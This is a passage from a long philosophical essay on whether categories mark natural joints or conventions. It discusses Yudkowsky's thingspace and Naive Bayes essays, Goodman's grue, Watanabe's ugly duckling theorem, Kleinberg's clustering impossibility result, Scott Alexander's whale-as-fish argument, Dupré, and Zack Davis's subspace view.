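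The second network adds a central unit for the category and links each feature only to that unit, so it needs just one link per feature. Activity runs from the observed features to the center and out to the unobserved ones in a single step.

*Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* sets out the conditions under which the second design loses nothing. *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (2008) returns to the two numbers that are both odd or both even, and adds a third variable Z, which records which of the two it is. Someone who knows that both numbers are even has four possibilities left for X and two for Y, and learning Y doesn't narrow down X any further. In bits,

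I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) + H(Y|Z) − H(X,Y|Z) = 2 + 1 − 3 = 0

Things that talk are much more likely than other things to wear clothes, have ten fingers and die of hemlock poisoning, so each of these features is evidence for the others. Yudkowsky suggests that among humans, though, the features are more or less unrelated, which makes them *conditionally independent* given that something is human. A human who never wears clothes is as likely to talk as any other, and a human with a missing finger is no less likely to wear clothes.

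*Naive Bayes* is a method of classification that assumes this holds for all the features at once. To find the odds that an object is a blegg, we start with the odds before looking at it and multiply by one ratio for each feature we observe:

P(blegg | features) / P(rube | features) = [P(blegg) / P(rube)] × Π [P(feature | blegg) / P(feature | rube)]

To use invented figures again, suppose the belt carries equal numbers of bleggs and rubes, and that 90% of bleggs but only 10% of rubes are egg-shaped. The same percentages are furred and glow, and purple is equally rare in both. The odds that a purple, furred egg is a blegg are 1 × 9 × 9 × 1, or 81 to 1, which is a 98.8% chance. The chance that it glows is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 89%.

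The second network can do the same calculation. Multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so we set the weight of each link to the logarithm of the matching ratio. The central unit adds up the weights and converts the total, t, into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)). For the purple egg, t is about 4.39, which gives 98.8% again.

The method is "naive" because its assumption, as Yudkowsky says, is rarely quite true. In the factory, palladium makes no difference to whether a blegg glows, as the assumption requires, but hardness and vanadium violate it. Only 92% of hard bleggs contain vanadium, compared with 98% of ordinary ones, so even among bleggs, hardness is evidence about vanadium. The second network has nowhere to store that fact, whereas the first can store it in the link between the two features. Yudkowsky guesses that brains are closer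 to the second design because it is fast and takes little computation. The drawback, he says, is that a worker who thought in terms of bleggs and rubes would probably not notice if sea-blue bleggs never glowed.

### Sixteen million ways to choose a day for tennis

Yudkowsky added a condition to his rule about dense regions a day later, in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008). His example, from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, is a computer program that has to learn which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, the air warm or cold, the humidity normal or high, and the wind strong or weak, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible kinds of day.

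A concept can be any set of days. Each of the 24 days is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible concepts. *Superexponential conceptspace*, on LessWrong (the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays), explains that n yes-or-no properties give 2ⁿ possible objects and 2^(2ⁿ) possible concepts.

Suppose the program learns that two sunny, warm, humid days were good, one with strong wind and one with weak, and that a rainy, cold, humid day with strong wind was bad. If it allows every possible concept, 2,097,152 still fit these examples. Exactly half of those include any given day it hasn't seen, so the program can't predict whether that day will be good. It can classify all 24 possible days only after it has seen every one.

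Now suppose the program considers only concepts that either fix a feature or ignore it, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind". There are 108 of these, plus one that rejects every day. Only six fit the three examples, and all six reject a cold, cloudy day, so the program can make a prediction. The difference grows with the number of features. With 40 yes-or-no features there are over a trillion possible objects, and a program that considers every concept needs all of them as examples. The restricted program needs about 64, if each one rules out half of the concepts that remain.

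Because of this restriction, the program can never learn that good days are those that are sunny or warm. But a learner with no restrictions can't generalize at all. Yudkowsky therefore says that the boundaries around dense regions must be simple. A jagged boundary drawn around exactly the things seen so far would be no help with the next one. Socrates was not shaped exactly like any earlier human, so nobody could have inferred from a list of exact shapes that hemlock would kill him.

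Yudkowsky also uses the number of possible concepts to answer people who say they can define a word any way they like. He compares someone who singles out wiggins for no reason to a detective who, with no evidence, wonders whether one particular citizen out of the whole population committed the murder.

This is a strong argument for having some restriction, but not for any particular one. The only reason the program can't express "sunny or warm" is how it lists its features. If the list had a single feature for days that are sunny or warm, the rule would be as simple as any other.

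### How much of this is new

Many readers found these ideas familiar. One commenter on the thingspace essay called them "not new; not even a little", and said that people in statistics and computing had long studied the same problem under the name "classification". Others have accused LessWrong more generally of badly reinventing analytic philosophy.

Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, describes an attempt to test the accusation by offering bounties for clear precedents in mainstream philosophy. The full survey proved too large, and it was partly unnecessary because Yudkowsky openly cites some of his inspirations, including the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and William James. Critics can also point to Wittgenstein and Rosch. But Reason thinks it unfair to single out Yudkowsky. Many philosophers went on looking for necessary and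 sufficient conditions for decades after Wittgenstein, and in 2011 David Chalmers published a method for settling verbal disputes that was nearly identical to one of Yudkowsky's. In both methods, people stop using the disputed word and say what they mean without it. Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher who read LessWrong as a graduate student, told Reason that it had struck him as "high-level amateur, low-level professional" philosophy.

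Luke Muehlhauser, an early member of the site, made a similar but friendlier complaint. In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012), he listed academic work that overlaps with Yudkowsky's essays and warned that the lack of citations would make readers think the essays more original than they are. He still judged most of their content probably original, though his list doesn't cover the thingspace essays.

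Most of the ideas in Yudkowsky's account of thingspace are older than the account itself. The argument about short names is close to Rosch's point about information and effort, and Naive Bayes is a standard method. Yudkowsky's contribution is mainly in how he combined them. Originality has no bearing on whether he is right, but a writer who works apart from the older literature may miss the objections in it. For example, the thingspace essays never mention Murphy and Medin's objection about which similarities count, even though it applies to them.

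### Information without clusters

Two variables can have high mutual information without their values forming separate dense regions, though Yudkowsky moves from one to the other as if they always went together. In his own example of robins, mass predicts volume very well, so the two have a lot of mutual information. But the points form a continuous line, with no gap at which to divide the robins into two kinds.

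The odd and even numbers are a more extreme case. If we draw the 32 combinations of X and Y as half a chessboard, eight squares across and four up, the 16 that can occur are all the squares of one color, spread evenly with no clusters. If we move the odd columns to the left and the even ones to the right, and separate the rows the same way, those 16 fill two solid blocks. The mutual information is 1 bit in both drawings, but whether we see clusters depends on which states we count as neighbors.

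Clusters can also exist without mutual information between the features. The six animals on the graph paper left the bottom-left corner empty. A gecko and a tortoise would go there, since they neither swim nor care for their young. Adding them makes four tight clusters with wide gaps between them. But half of the swimmers care for their young, and so do half of the non-swimmers, so knowing whether an animal swims doesn't help predict whether it cares for its young. Words for the four groups would be useful only if they helped predict other features, such as gills or fur.

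So the argument about wiggins supports having words that help people make inferences. It doesn't show that the things those words apply to form separate clusters. Birds do seem to form a cluster, but it takes a further observation to establish that.

### Whose distances?

How dense a region looks depends on the scale used to measure it, a difficulty that mutual information avoids. Suppose a survey finds 50 species of animal that weigh between 1 and 10 grams and 50 that weigh between 10 and 100. On a scale marked in grams, the first 50 span 9 units and the others span 90, so the light animals look like a dense cluster. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase, each group spans one step and neither is denser. (Changing from grams to kilograms wouldn't matter, because it changes the density everywhere by the same factor.) *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation*,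 a post on the forum for the statistical software Stan, makes the general point that a probability density changes whenever the metric changes, while the underlying distribution carries the same information.

An animal's weight, by contrast, predicts its diet equally well whether we record it in grams or in logarithms of grams. But mutual information does depend on which features we choose. If we record each robin's density instead of its mass, we will learn very little about its volume.

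When Yudkowsky calls a combination of traits unusually common, he means more common than we would expect from the traits' separate frequencies. The ratio of actual to expected frequency stays the same if we change the scale of each feature separately, so he might avoid the problem of scale by restating his rule in terms of that ratio. But the rule would then no longer match the picture of galaxies of birds, because a combination can be ten times as common as expected and still be so rare that its region of thingspace is almost empty.

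The distances in that picture come from human judgments of similarity, so the picture is weak evidence that the structure existed before the categories. If people find robins and penguins alike partly because they already think of both as birds, the picture will show a bird cluster even if the birds themselves don't form one. A commenter on the thingspace essay observed that a penguin is nearer to an eagle by ancestry but nearer to a salmon by habitat.

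When a reader of the mutual information essay asked what the metric was, Yudkowsky replied that thingspace might not need one, depending on how people draw their boundaries. He is right about Naive Bayes, which uses only the frequency of each feature in each category. For methods that do need distances, he mentioned a "standard cheap trick" of rescaling the space until the standard deviation is 1 in every direction. The reader objected that one can't picture a concentration of points without a metric, and that rescaling doesn't supply one. For example, the straight-line distance from (1, 1, 1) is 1.7 to (2, 2, 2) and 3 to (4, 1, 1), but if we add up the differences in each coordinate instead, both distances are 3. In *[SEQ RERUN] Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (2012), a thread for people rereading the essay, a commenter who sets the range to 1 at work, rather than the standard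 deviation, called all such choices arbitrary.

Naive Bayes starts with the categories already in place, so it can't explain where they come from. One could instead search for a grouping that makes the features independent within each group. This needs no distances, and John Wentworth later developed an idea of this kind. But thingspace as Yudkowsky describes it is badly suited to such a search. Knowing that something is a robin doesn't make its mass and volume independent, since heavier robins are still larger. And because thingspace has a dimension for every property, however redundant, some properties will count several times. Yudkowsky concedes that the space may be "too poorly defined to have anything you could call a size".

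He also calls his density rule "chicken-and-eggish". People can't estimate how dense a region is until they have drawn some boundaries, because they need to decide what to count and which differences to record. And if they already knew the full probability distribution, they could make every inference directly from it and wouldn't need boundaries. This seems to conflict with his earlier claim that the structure comes first and the concept follows. The two are compatible if he means that birds form a cluster whatever anyone thinks, but people with limited minds need concepts to discover it. In that case, the concepts people start with may affect which clusters they find.

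Yudkowsky uses "density" both for how many birds are in a region and for how strongly someone believes that a particular robin is there. One commenter insisted on the second sense, saying that probabilities exist in minds and not in the world outside them. If so, a dense region is a fact about someone's beliefs, and finding one is not the same as discovering a division among birds. The view that categories are discovered is easier to defend if density means counts of actual birds.

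### Spargs

In a comment on the essay about simple words, Ben Jones offered a counterexample. He collects vanadium and can carry only small rocks back to his extraction plant. A rock's size has nothing to do with how much vanadium it contains. He calls small rocks that contain vanadium "Spargs" because "I found five Spargs today" is quicker to say. This raises the question of whether the word "Sparg" is a lie.

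The word "Sparg" seems to fail the rule for wiggins, because Spargs are no more common than chance predicts, and a rock's being a Sparg is no guide to anything else about it. But the word saves Jones time, because he talks about Spargs far more often than he comes across them. An efficient code gives short names to frequent *messages*, and people don't mention things in proportion to how many of them there are. They talk about tigers, for example, more often than the number of tigers would suggest.

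Other commenters tried to fit Spargs into the theory. One suggested that being small and containing vanadium together correlate with usefulness to Jones more strongly than either property does alone. Another imagined watching Jones return to the plant and noticing that the rocks he carries are small and contain vanadium surprisingly often. Both the observer and Jones could then call those rocks Spargs, because a regularity doesn't have to come from an object's own physical properties. In the 2012 thread, a reader similarly defended wiggins by arguing that if someone likes people with green eyes and black hair, the word helps others make inferences about that person.

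These replies save the rule, but it then excludes few words, because if being useful to somebody counts as a feature, any word that somebody has a use for will pass. Someone in the original discussion tried to keep the rule strict by arguing that what people want is subjective and the joints in reality are not. A casting director may need a word for people with green eyes and black hair, but the word gives nobody any reason to expect such people to have anything else in common. That distinction seems right, and it means that a word can be good without marking a joint. Another commenter accepted this, writing, "It's legitimate for us to have a word for any reason." Davis returned to the problem in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), where he grants that ancient sailors had a legitimate reason to want a word that covered salmon, sharks and dolphins.

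## The case that categories are conventions

If ancient sailors could group dolphins with sharks and salmon without making a mistake, perhaps any grouping is allowed. A *conventionalist* about categories holds that no grouping can be mistaken, because people settle what counts as a fish much as they settle which side of the road to drive on. They can choose badly or break a rule that everyone around them follows, but no fact about the animals makes one choice true and another false.

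The best arguments for conventionalism are meant to show that likeness itself depends on choices that observing the world can't settle. They are a response to the obvious objection that some things are more alike than others, and that a good category groups the things that are alike.

### Alike in what respect?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He considers several ways of saying what it is for two things to be alike. If they only have to share at least one property, everything is like everything else. If they have to share all their properties, nothing is like anything else. We could say instead that two things are more alike the more properties they share, but Goodman argues that any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two. (The proof comes below.)

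Goodman argues that even if only important properties count toward similarity, which ones are important depends on who is comparing the things and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander might compare suitcases by shape and color, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner. In another of his examples, two glasses hold colorless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The colorless liquids look more alike, but one is water, the other is hydrochloric acid, and the red one is water with vegetable dye. To someone who is thirsty, the two glasses of water are more alike.

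Goodman compares similarity with motion. "It is moving" becomes a complete statement once someone names a frame of reference, but naming the respect in which two things are alike makes the word "alike" redundant. To say that two suitcases are alike in being red is just to say that both are red, so their likeness can't explain why we call them both red.

Even simple qualities are hard to order by similarity. If we order musical notes by frequency, middle C is much closer to the D beside it than to the C an octave higher, but it doesn't obviously sound more like the D. Psychologists have built maps of colors and sounds from people's judgments in the laboratory. Goodman thinks these maps create a standard of similarity as much as they record one. If he is right, so does Yudkowsky's picture of birds, which places them at distances chosen to match human judgments.

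Goodman makes a good case that "these are alike" is incomplete until someone says in what respect. It doesn't follow that likeness is arbitrary once the respect is specified. For example, chemistry determines which glasses of liquid are alike in being safe to drink.

### Green and grue

Goodman argues that predictive success can't tell us which respects of similarity are the right ones. Suppose a scientist measures the pressure and volume of some material, and the results lie on a straight line. Wherever the next point falls, some curve will pass through it and all the earlier ones. Goodman says he can therefore promise that the future will resemble the past, though he can't say how.

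He had already sharpened the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, *grue*. Given a future date, such as January 1, 2050, a thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. All the emeralds that people have examined so far are green, so they are also grue. If they are evidence that all emeralds are green, they seem to be equally good evidence that all emeralds are grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones that miners first dig up in 2050 will be blue.

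To most people, "grue" seems contrived because its definition includes a date, but Goodman argued that this depends on which words a person starts with. Call a thing *bleen* if it is blue and somebody examines it before 2050, or if it is green and nobody does. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which applies to grue things that somebody examines before 2050 and to bleen things that nobody does.

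This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's advice to draw simple boundaries, because the two groups of speakers will disagree about which boundaries are simple. His tennis program had a milder version of the same problem with "sunny or warm".

Goodman was arguing partly against Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher who hoped to derive the probabilities of predictions from logic. Carnap proposed a rule that favors uniform worlds. Take two emeralds, one that somebody examines before 2050 and one that nobody examines until later, and suppose that each is either green or blue. Carnap's rule gives a probability of 1/3 to both being green, 1/3 to both being blue and 1/3 to one of each, which it splits into 1/6 for each order. If the first emerald turns out to be green, the chance that the second is green too is

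(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

People who speak of grue and bleen can apply the same rule to their own words. After seeing that the first emerald is grue, they conclude that the second has a 2/3 chance of being grue. If nobody examines the second emerald before 2050, being grue means being blue, so they give it only a 1/3 chance of being green. Both groups apply the same formula to the same evidence but expect different colors.

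Goodman's own solution was that "green" is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions, while nobody has used "grue" in any. He didn't claim that green is a more natural category than grue. In his essay on similarity, he suggests that our habits of prediction set the standards of similarity, and not the other way around. Both ideas strongly support the conventionalist view.

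One objection is that an instrument can detect whether a stone is green without a calendar, but needs a calendar to detect whether it is grue. This seems to be a real difference between the two words. Goodman could reply that speakers of the other language would say that the same instrument detects grue stones until 2050 and, among stones first examined after that, bleen ones. The reply is consistent, but it is hard to believe that the instrument is what changes.

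The riddle can also count against conventionalism. In the Oxford thesis *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*, Olson treats it as a reductio ad absurdum of the view that things are alike because they share a property or because the same concept or word applies to them. Olson argues that anyone who holds this view has no good answer to a skeptic who thinks predictions about grue are as sound as predictions about green. Almost everyone is sure that the predictions about green are sounder, so we might conclude that green things are alike in some way that doesn't depend on our having a word for them.

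### The ugly duckling

In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), the Japanese physicist Satosi Watanabe proves a general theorem that covers both grue and a puzzle he had named the "theorem of the ugly duckling", after Hans Christian Andersen's story about a young swan that grows up among ducks. According to the ugly duckling theorem, if we count every property equally, the swan is as similar to a duckling as two ducklings are to each other.

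Suppose three birds hatch in one nest. The first two are yellow ducklings, and the last is the gray ugly duckling. Let every possible group of these birds count as a property, including the group with no members. Each bird is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups, and we can find a description for each.

| Property | First duckling | Second duckling | Ugly duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
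| Made of brass | no | no | no |
| Hatched first | yes | no | no |
| Hatched second | no | yes | no |
| Gray | no | no | yes |
| Yellow | yes | yes | no |
| Hatched first or last | yes | no | yes |
| Hatched after another bird | no | yes | yes |
| A bird | yes | yes | yes |

The two yellow ducklings match on four of the eight properties, since both are yellow, both are birds, neither is brass, and neither is gray. The first duckling and the ugly duckling also match on four, since both are birds, both hatched first or last, neither is brass, and neither hatched second. The second duckling and the ugly duckling match on four as well.

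To prove this for any number of objects, n, we set aside any two of them, a and b. The other n − 2 objects form 2ⁿ⁻² groups. Each of these gives four groups of the full set, because we can add both a and b, neither, only a, or only b. The two objects agree in the first two cases and disagree in the others. So they agree on 2 × 2ⁿ⁻² = 2ⁿ⁻¹ properties, which is exactly half of the 2ⁿ total.

Yudkowsky's tennis example already contained this result, since any two of the 24 kinds of day agree on exactly half of the possible concepts.

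Watanabe concluded that people who find some things more alike than others must be giving some properties more weight. If "yellow" and "gray" count ten times as much as the rest, the two yellow ducklings score 22 for agreement and the other pairs score 4. If we instead give the extra weight to "hatched second" and "hatched first or last", the ugly duckling and the first duckling score 22. We can't determine which weights to use by counting more properties.

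Many philosophers would reject the list. "Hatched first or last" hardly seems to be a property, so perhaps we should count only real properties. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, argues that this is harder than it looks. He measures the resemblance between two things by dividing the number of properties they share by the number that at least one of them has. Every pair in the table then scores 2/6, or 1/3.

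If we drop properties that nothing in this nest has, such as being made of brass, every pair still scores 1/3, because those properties were never part of the sum. If we instead keep only the most specific properties, which here are the three that each apply to a single bird, no two birds share a property and every pair scores zero.

We could also ban properties that combine others with "or", but this may exclude ordinary colors along with the oddities. Blumson points out that being red amounts to being scarlet, crimson, maroon or some other shade of red, whether or not anyone uses the word "or". In his influential theory of properties, the philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties that combine others with "and" but rejected those formed with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that Armstrong's rules leave each thing with at most one property, so all resemblances are again zero.

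Blumson's position is close to Watanabe's. He keeps all the properties and weights them by how natural or important they are. Whether the weights are conventional depends on which of these he uses. If some properties are more natural than others regardless of what anyone cares about, the weights are facts about the world. Weights based on importance depend on our interests, so how similar two things are would vary with who is comparing them, as in Goodman's suitcase example. Conventionalists and believers in natural joints can both accept the theorem, because it shows that weights are needed but not where they come from.

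### Pints, quarts and clusters

Measurements come in units, though they may seem safer than yes-or-no properties because nobody has to make up oddities like "hatched first or last". Suppose four households leave these orders for the milkman: nothing, 4 pints of milk, 3 eggs, and 4 pints of milk with 3 eggs. With milk as the first coordinate, the orders are the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 3).

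To form two groups, we pair each order with its nearest neighbor. Orders that differ only in eggs are 3 apart and orders that differ only in milk are 4 apart, so the households that want milk form one group and those that don't form the other. Now suppose the milkman writes the orders in quarts. Each quart is two pints, so the first coordinate halves and the points become (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). Orders that differ only in milk are now 2 apart, so the groups become the households that want eggs and those that don't, even though no household has changed its order.

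Yudkowsky's "cheap trick" of rescaling every direction to a standard deviation of 1 doesn't help here, because it turns the four points into a square, where each point has two equally close neighbors instead of a single closest one.

This isn't a problem for every kind of data. On a street map, a meter east is the same length as a meter north, so no one has to decide how to compare them. The trouble starts when the features are of different sorts, as milk and eggs are, and most of the features people use to classify animals are of different sorts. (John Wentworth's later attempt to define clusters without a metric is partly a way around this.)

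Even if everyone agrees on the distances, they still need a method for turning distances into groups. In 2002 the American computer scientist Jon Kleinberg set out three conditions that a good method might be expected to meet:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the groups, so it makes no difference whether we measure in miles or kilometers.
- *Richness*: for every possible grouping of the points, there are some distances that would make the method produce it.
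- *Consistency*: if the method produces certain groups, and we then shorten distances within them and lengthen distances between them, it produces the same groups again.

Kleinberg proved that no method can meet all three conditions. Suppose one did, and we used it to group four houses. By richness, some set of distances makes the method put each house in its own group, and another set makes it put all four in one group. If we multiply the second set by a number large enough to make its shortest distance longer than the longest in the first, the houses stay in one group by scale invariance. But we could also reach these enlarged distances by lengthening every distance in the first set, where each house was its own group. That would only move groups farther apart, so by consistency each house should stay in its own group, which contradicts the result we got by scaling.

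A method can meet any two of the conditions. One family of methods starts by joining the closest points and continues until it meets a stopping rule. A method that always stops at two groups can never produce three, so it fails richness. One that never joins houses more than a kilometer apart fails scale invariance.

A third rule joins houses whose distance is at most half the largest distance on the map. *Kleinberg’s Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, an online exposition of the proof, shows how a rule of this type fails consistency. If three houses stand at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1 kilometer, half the largest distance is 500 meters, so none of them join. If two of the houses are then moved apart until all three stand in a row, with 1 kilometer between neighbors and 2 between the ends, half the largest distance becomes 1 kilometer. All three houses then join, so moving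 two houses apart has put them in the same group.

A conventionalist can say that every method gives up some reasonable requirement, and that people have to choose which one. But consistency is less reasonable than it sounds. Suppose six houses stand in a row, 100 meters apart, and a method puts them in one group. The owners then move them into two clumps of three, with a meter between neighboring houses in each clump and 98 meters between the clumps. Every distance is now shorter, so consistency requires the method to keep finding one group, even though anyone looking at the houses would see two.

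Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman replied to Kleinberg by rewriting his three conditions to apply to measures that score the quality of any grouping, rather than to methods that output a single grouping. They found measures that meet all three. The new version of consistency requires only that a grouping's score doesn't fall when its groups tighten and move apart. Another grouping's score can rise more and overtake it, as should happen when the six houses form two clumps.

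Kleinberg's theorem doesn't show that clustering is hopeless, but researchers still have to choose how to do it. Many measures of clustering quality meet the conditions in Ben-David and Ackerman's reply to Kleinberg, and two such measures can rank the same groupings differently. Hennig found that statisticians have no agreed definition of a "true" cluster, and he recommends that researchers state what they want the clusters for and choose a method that suits that purpose.

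How much the choice of clustering method matters depends on the data. If the points have no clear gaps between them, different methods can give very different answers, and the conventionalist has a strong case. But most sensible methods will find the same groups when those groups are tight and far apart, so it is harder to argue that the method created them. Popular methods such as k-means also satisfy a weakened version of Kleinberg's conditions when the groups are well separated.

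### Solomon's ministries

In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014) argues informally for conventionalism. His essay begins with atheists who say the Bible must be wrong because it calls the whale that swallowed Jonah a fish. Alexander thinks the ancient Hebrews could have sequenced every sea animal's genome and still called a whale a fish without being mistaken.

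He imagines a time traveler who tries to correct King Solomon about whales. The traveler's translator isn't very good, so he gives herring and bass as examples of fish, and cows and sheep as examples of mammals. Solomon tells him that the Hebrew words are *dag* and *behemah*, and the traveler announces that a whale is a behemah. Solomon laughs and says that a dag is a finned creature that swims in the sea, and a behemah is a legged creature that walks on land. The traveler brings up genes, and then the tiny hairs that whales have, but Solomon only wants to know which of his ministries should be in charge of blubber and whale oil. The Ministry of Dag is on the coast and has people who work on ships, while the Ministry of Behemah has hunters on horseback.

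Ten years of lessons in evolution might not change Solomon's mind. He could accept everything the traveler told him, agree that closely related animals deserve a word of their own, and suggest that the traveler invent one, since "behemah" is taken. The traveler would be wrong to think that Solomon had a false belief about whales. If he pointed out that eminent professors use the word "fish" his way, he would be making an argument about status. (Samuel Judd had a practical reason for siding with the professors. According to an interview with the historian D. Graham Burnett by Najafi (2007), he turned the oil inspector away by citing the latest scientific authorities.)

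Alexander builds on Yudkowsky's second network, which has a central unit for the category. Planets tend to be large and round, to orbit in roughly the same plane and to have cleared their surroundings of debris. The word "planet" saves effort because these features usually go together. Pluto has some of them and lacks others, and once astronomers know which, they have nothing more to find out about whether it is a planet. They can vote on whether to call it one, but Alexander would rather they admitted that the word assumes the features go together, and that in Pluto they don't.

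He treats whales the same way. Most fish have all the usual features of fish and most mammals have all the usual features of mammals, so people need a tiebreaker only for a few odd animals, and biologists use ancestry. He thinks it is worth sticking to their choice because everyone already expects it, but he calls it "kind of arbitrary" because it reflects how much biologists care about ancestry.

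The essay's main comparison is between categories and national borders. Suppose the United Nations asks someone to draw the border between Israel and a Palestinian state. No line is the correct one, though some are much better than others. Making the Palestinian state a perfect circle around one Israeli city would be ridiculous, but it would not be false. Real borders are often strange for reasons that mattered to somebody. Turkey kept a tiny plot in the middle of a Syrian village because it holds the tomb of an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks. Namibia has a long, thin panhandle because its German colonizers wanted to reach the Zambezi River.

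Alexander says that a category "fish" containing herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid because it would serve no purpose anyone could have, but it would not be a factual error. He considers it a brute fact that whales have little hairs, but thinks whether they are fish is negotiable. He then applies the argument to the classification of transgender people.

Alexander is right that Solomon has made no mistake about whales. But his story is easy to accept partly because Solomon and the traveler can each keep their own word. It also relies heavily on the word "stupid". A category of herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be useless because knowing that something belongs to it tells us almost nothing else about that thing. People rarely expect a border to tell them more about what falls inside it, which is roughly where Davis begins his reply.

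Alexander later qualified the essay. According to Davis's *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, he added a note in December 2019 saying that people had misread him as telling them not to worry about how they define words. He says they should worry, because bad definitions cause confusion and make it easier to deceive people. In most cases, he adds, the plausible definitions are "limited to a few possibilities suggested by the territory", and the penalties get worse the further people stray from them. This is a large concession, because it means convention only chooses among candidates that the territory suggests.

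### Many real kinds

John Dupré also lets people classify by their interests, but he doesn't conclude that the resulting categories are mere conventions. In his view, which he calls *promiscuous realism*, an animal belongs to many real kinds at once, and people with different interests pick out different ones. Solomon's dag and the biologist's mammals would both be real kinds.

On this view, biologists have no special authority over everyday words. Dupré supports this with the example of "whale". Zoologists divide whales, dolphins and porpoises into baleen whales, such as the blue whale, and toothed whales, such as the sperm whale. Dolphins are more closely related to the toothed whales than the toothed whales are to the baleen whales, so no branch of the family tree includes both sorts of whale but leaves out dolphins. Dupré concludes that English speakers don't call dolphins whales because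 dolphins "aren't big enough".

Someone who corrects a child by saying "a whale is not a fish" is using two systems of classification in one sentence, because ancestry decides what counts as a fish and size helps decide what counts as a whale. People do this without trouble, which is some evidence for Dupré's pluralism. An older system grouped the whale with the sturgeon as "royal fish".

Dupré and Alexander would probably agree on the facts about whales and on what Solomon should do with them. They disagree about whether a category that suits a purpose picks out a real kind. Dupré thinks it does, which has the advantage of explaining why the category suits the purpose: large animals really are alike in ways that matter to whalers, and sea creatures are alike in ways that matter to a ministry with ships. But a pluralist has to limit which groups count as real kinds. If every group that somebody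 might have a use for is a real kind, then "hatched first or last" is one too, and calling a kind real no longer tells us much.

### Why some conventions work better

Driving on the left is a good example of a convention because it works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. Categories are rarely like that. If sailors tell Solomon that they have caught a new sort of dag, he can expect that it has fins and that catching it requires a ship. If he decreed a word for herring, dragonflies and asteroids, everyone in the kingdom could learn to use it perfectly, but it would still be useless. People would agree on how to use both words, so agreement can't explain why only "dag" is useful.

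Entrenchment doesn't explain it either. Goodman can say that we trust "green" because people have long used it successfully, but that doesn't explain why it has been successful. Suppose someone had chosen 1900 as the date in the definition of grue. Anyone who bet in 1899 that emeralds first found from 1900 on would be grue would have lost again and again, while people who bet on green would have kept winning. Goodman can correctly point out that a version of grue with a date still to come has passed every test that green has, so the record can't prove that green will go on winning. But the versions whose dates have passed have failed, and their failure wasn't the result of an agreement.

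The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that natural selection gave people their sense of similarity. Animals that grouped things in ways that led to bad predictions tended to die before they could breed. This may well explain why almost everyone finds "green" more natural than "grue". But selection can favor one grouping over another only if that grouping already works better, so Quine's suggestion assumes the difference that a conventionalist has to explain.

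A modest conventionalist can accept all this and say that the regularities exist in the world and people only decide which ones to name. This view is compatible with most of what Alexander says about whales, and with Goodman's point that somebody has to choose the respects in which things are compared. But people can then no longer set the weights that Watanabe asked for however they like. Someone who gives extra weight to having hatched first or last can group the ugly duckling with the first duckling, but he would then wrongly expect them to grow into the same kind of bird.

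## The view that purposes choose the features and data choose the boundary

In 2008 Yudkowsky told people who put dolphins on a list of fish to stop playing "nitwit games". Six years later Alexander argued that King Solomon could call a whale a fish without making a mistake. Zack Davis thinks each was partly right. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* he argues that people's purposes determine which features to compare, and the data then determine where to draw the boundary.

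He illustrates this with lists of four numbers. Suppose the first two record features that suit an animal to life in water, and the last two record features that mammals share.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fish | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Typical mammal | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Dolphin | 1.1 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 10.2 |

On the first two features alone, the dolphin is 0.14 from the fish and 9.8 from the mammal. On the last two, it is 0.22 from the mammal and 11.6 from the fish. Davis calls each pair of features a *subspace*, which is the space that remains when we ignore the other features. The dolphin belongs to a different cluster in each subspace, and there is no contradiction in that. (If we use all four features, it is slightly nearer the mammal but not close to either.)

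Each grouping supports some predictions and not others. Someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can correctly guess that they have fins and a streamlined shape. But he would be wrong to guess that they lay eggs, as 97% of known fish species do.

A conventionalist could reply that a joint in nature is only a joint because we care about it. Davis answers that it is a joint because it "helps us think about the things we care about". He compares two maps. A political map leaves out all mountains because its users want to know about something else, so its maker has chosen which features to show. A man whose sister died climbing Everest might leave it off a map of mountains because seeing it makes him sad, but he would then be misreporting a feature that his map is supposed to show.

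### Changing the word but keeping the concept

Suppose there are two equally common clusters of objects, one around [1, 2, 3] and the other around [2, 4, 6]. People call objects in the first cluster Foos and those in the second Quuxes. Someone then announces that "Foo" will cover both. When he sees an object whose first number is 2, he calls it a Foo but still predicts that its other numbers are 4 and 6. He concludes that his new definition is as good as the old one.

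Davis replies that this man isn't using his new category. The average Foo, in the new sense, has (2 + 4)/2 = 3 as its second number and (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 as its third, so he should predict those values. Seeing the 2 doesn't change these predictions, because Davis assumes, as Naive Bayes does, that one feature is evidence about another only through the category. To predict 4 and 6, the man must still be treating Quuxes as a separate group, though he no longer has a word for them.

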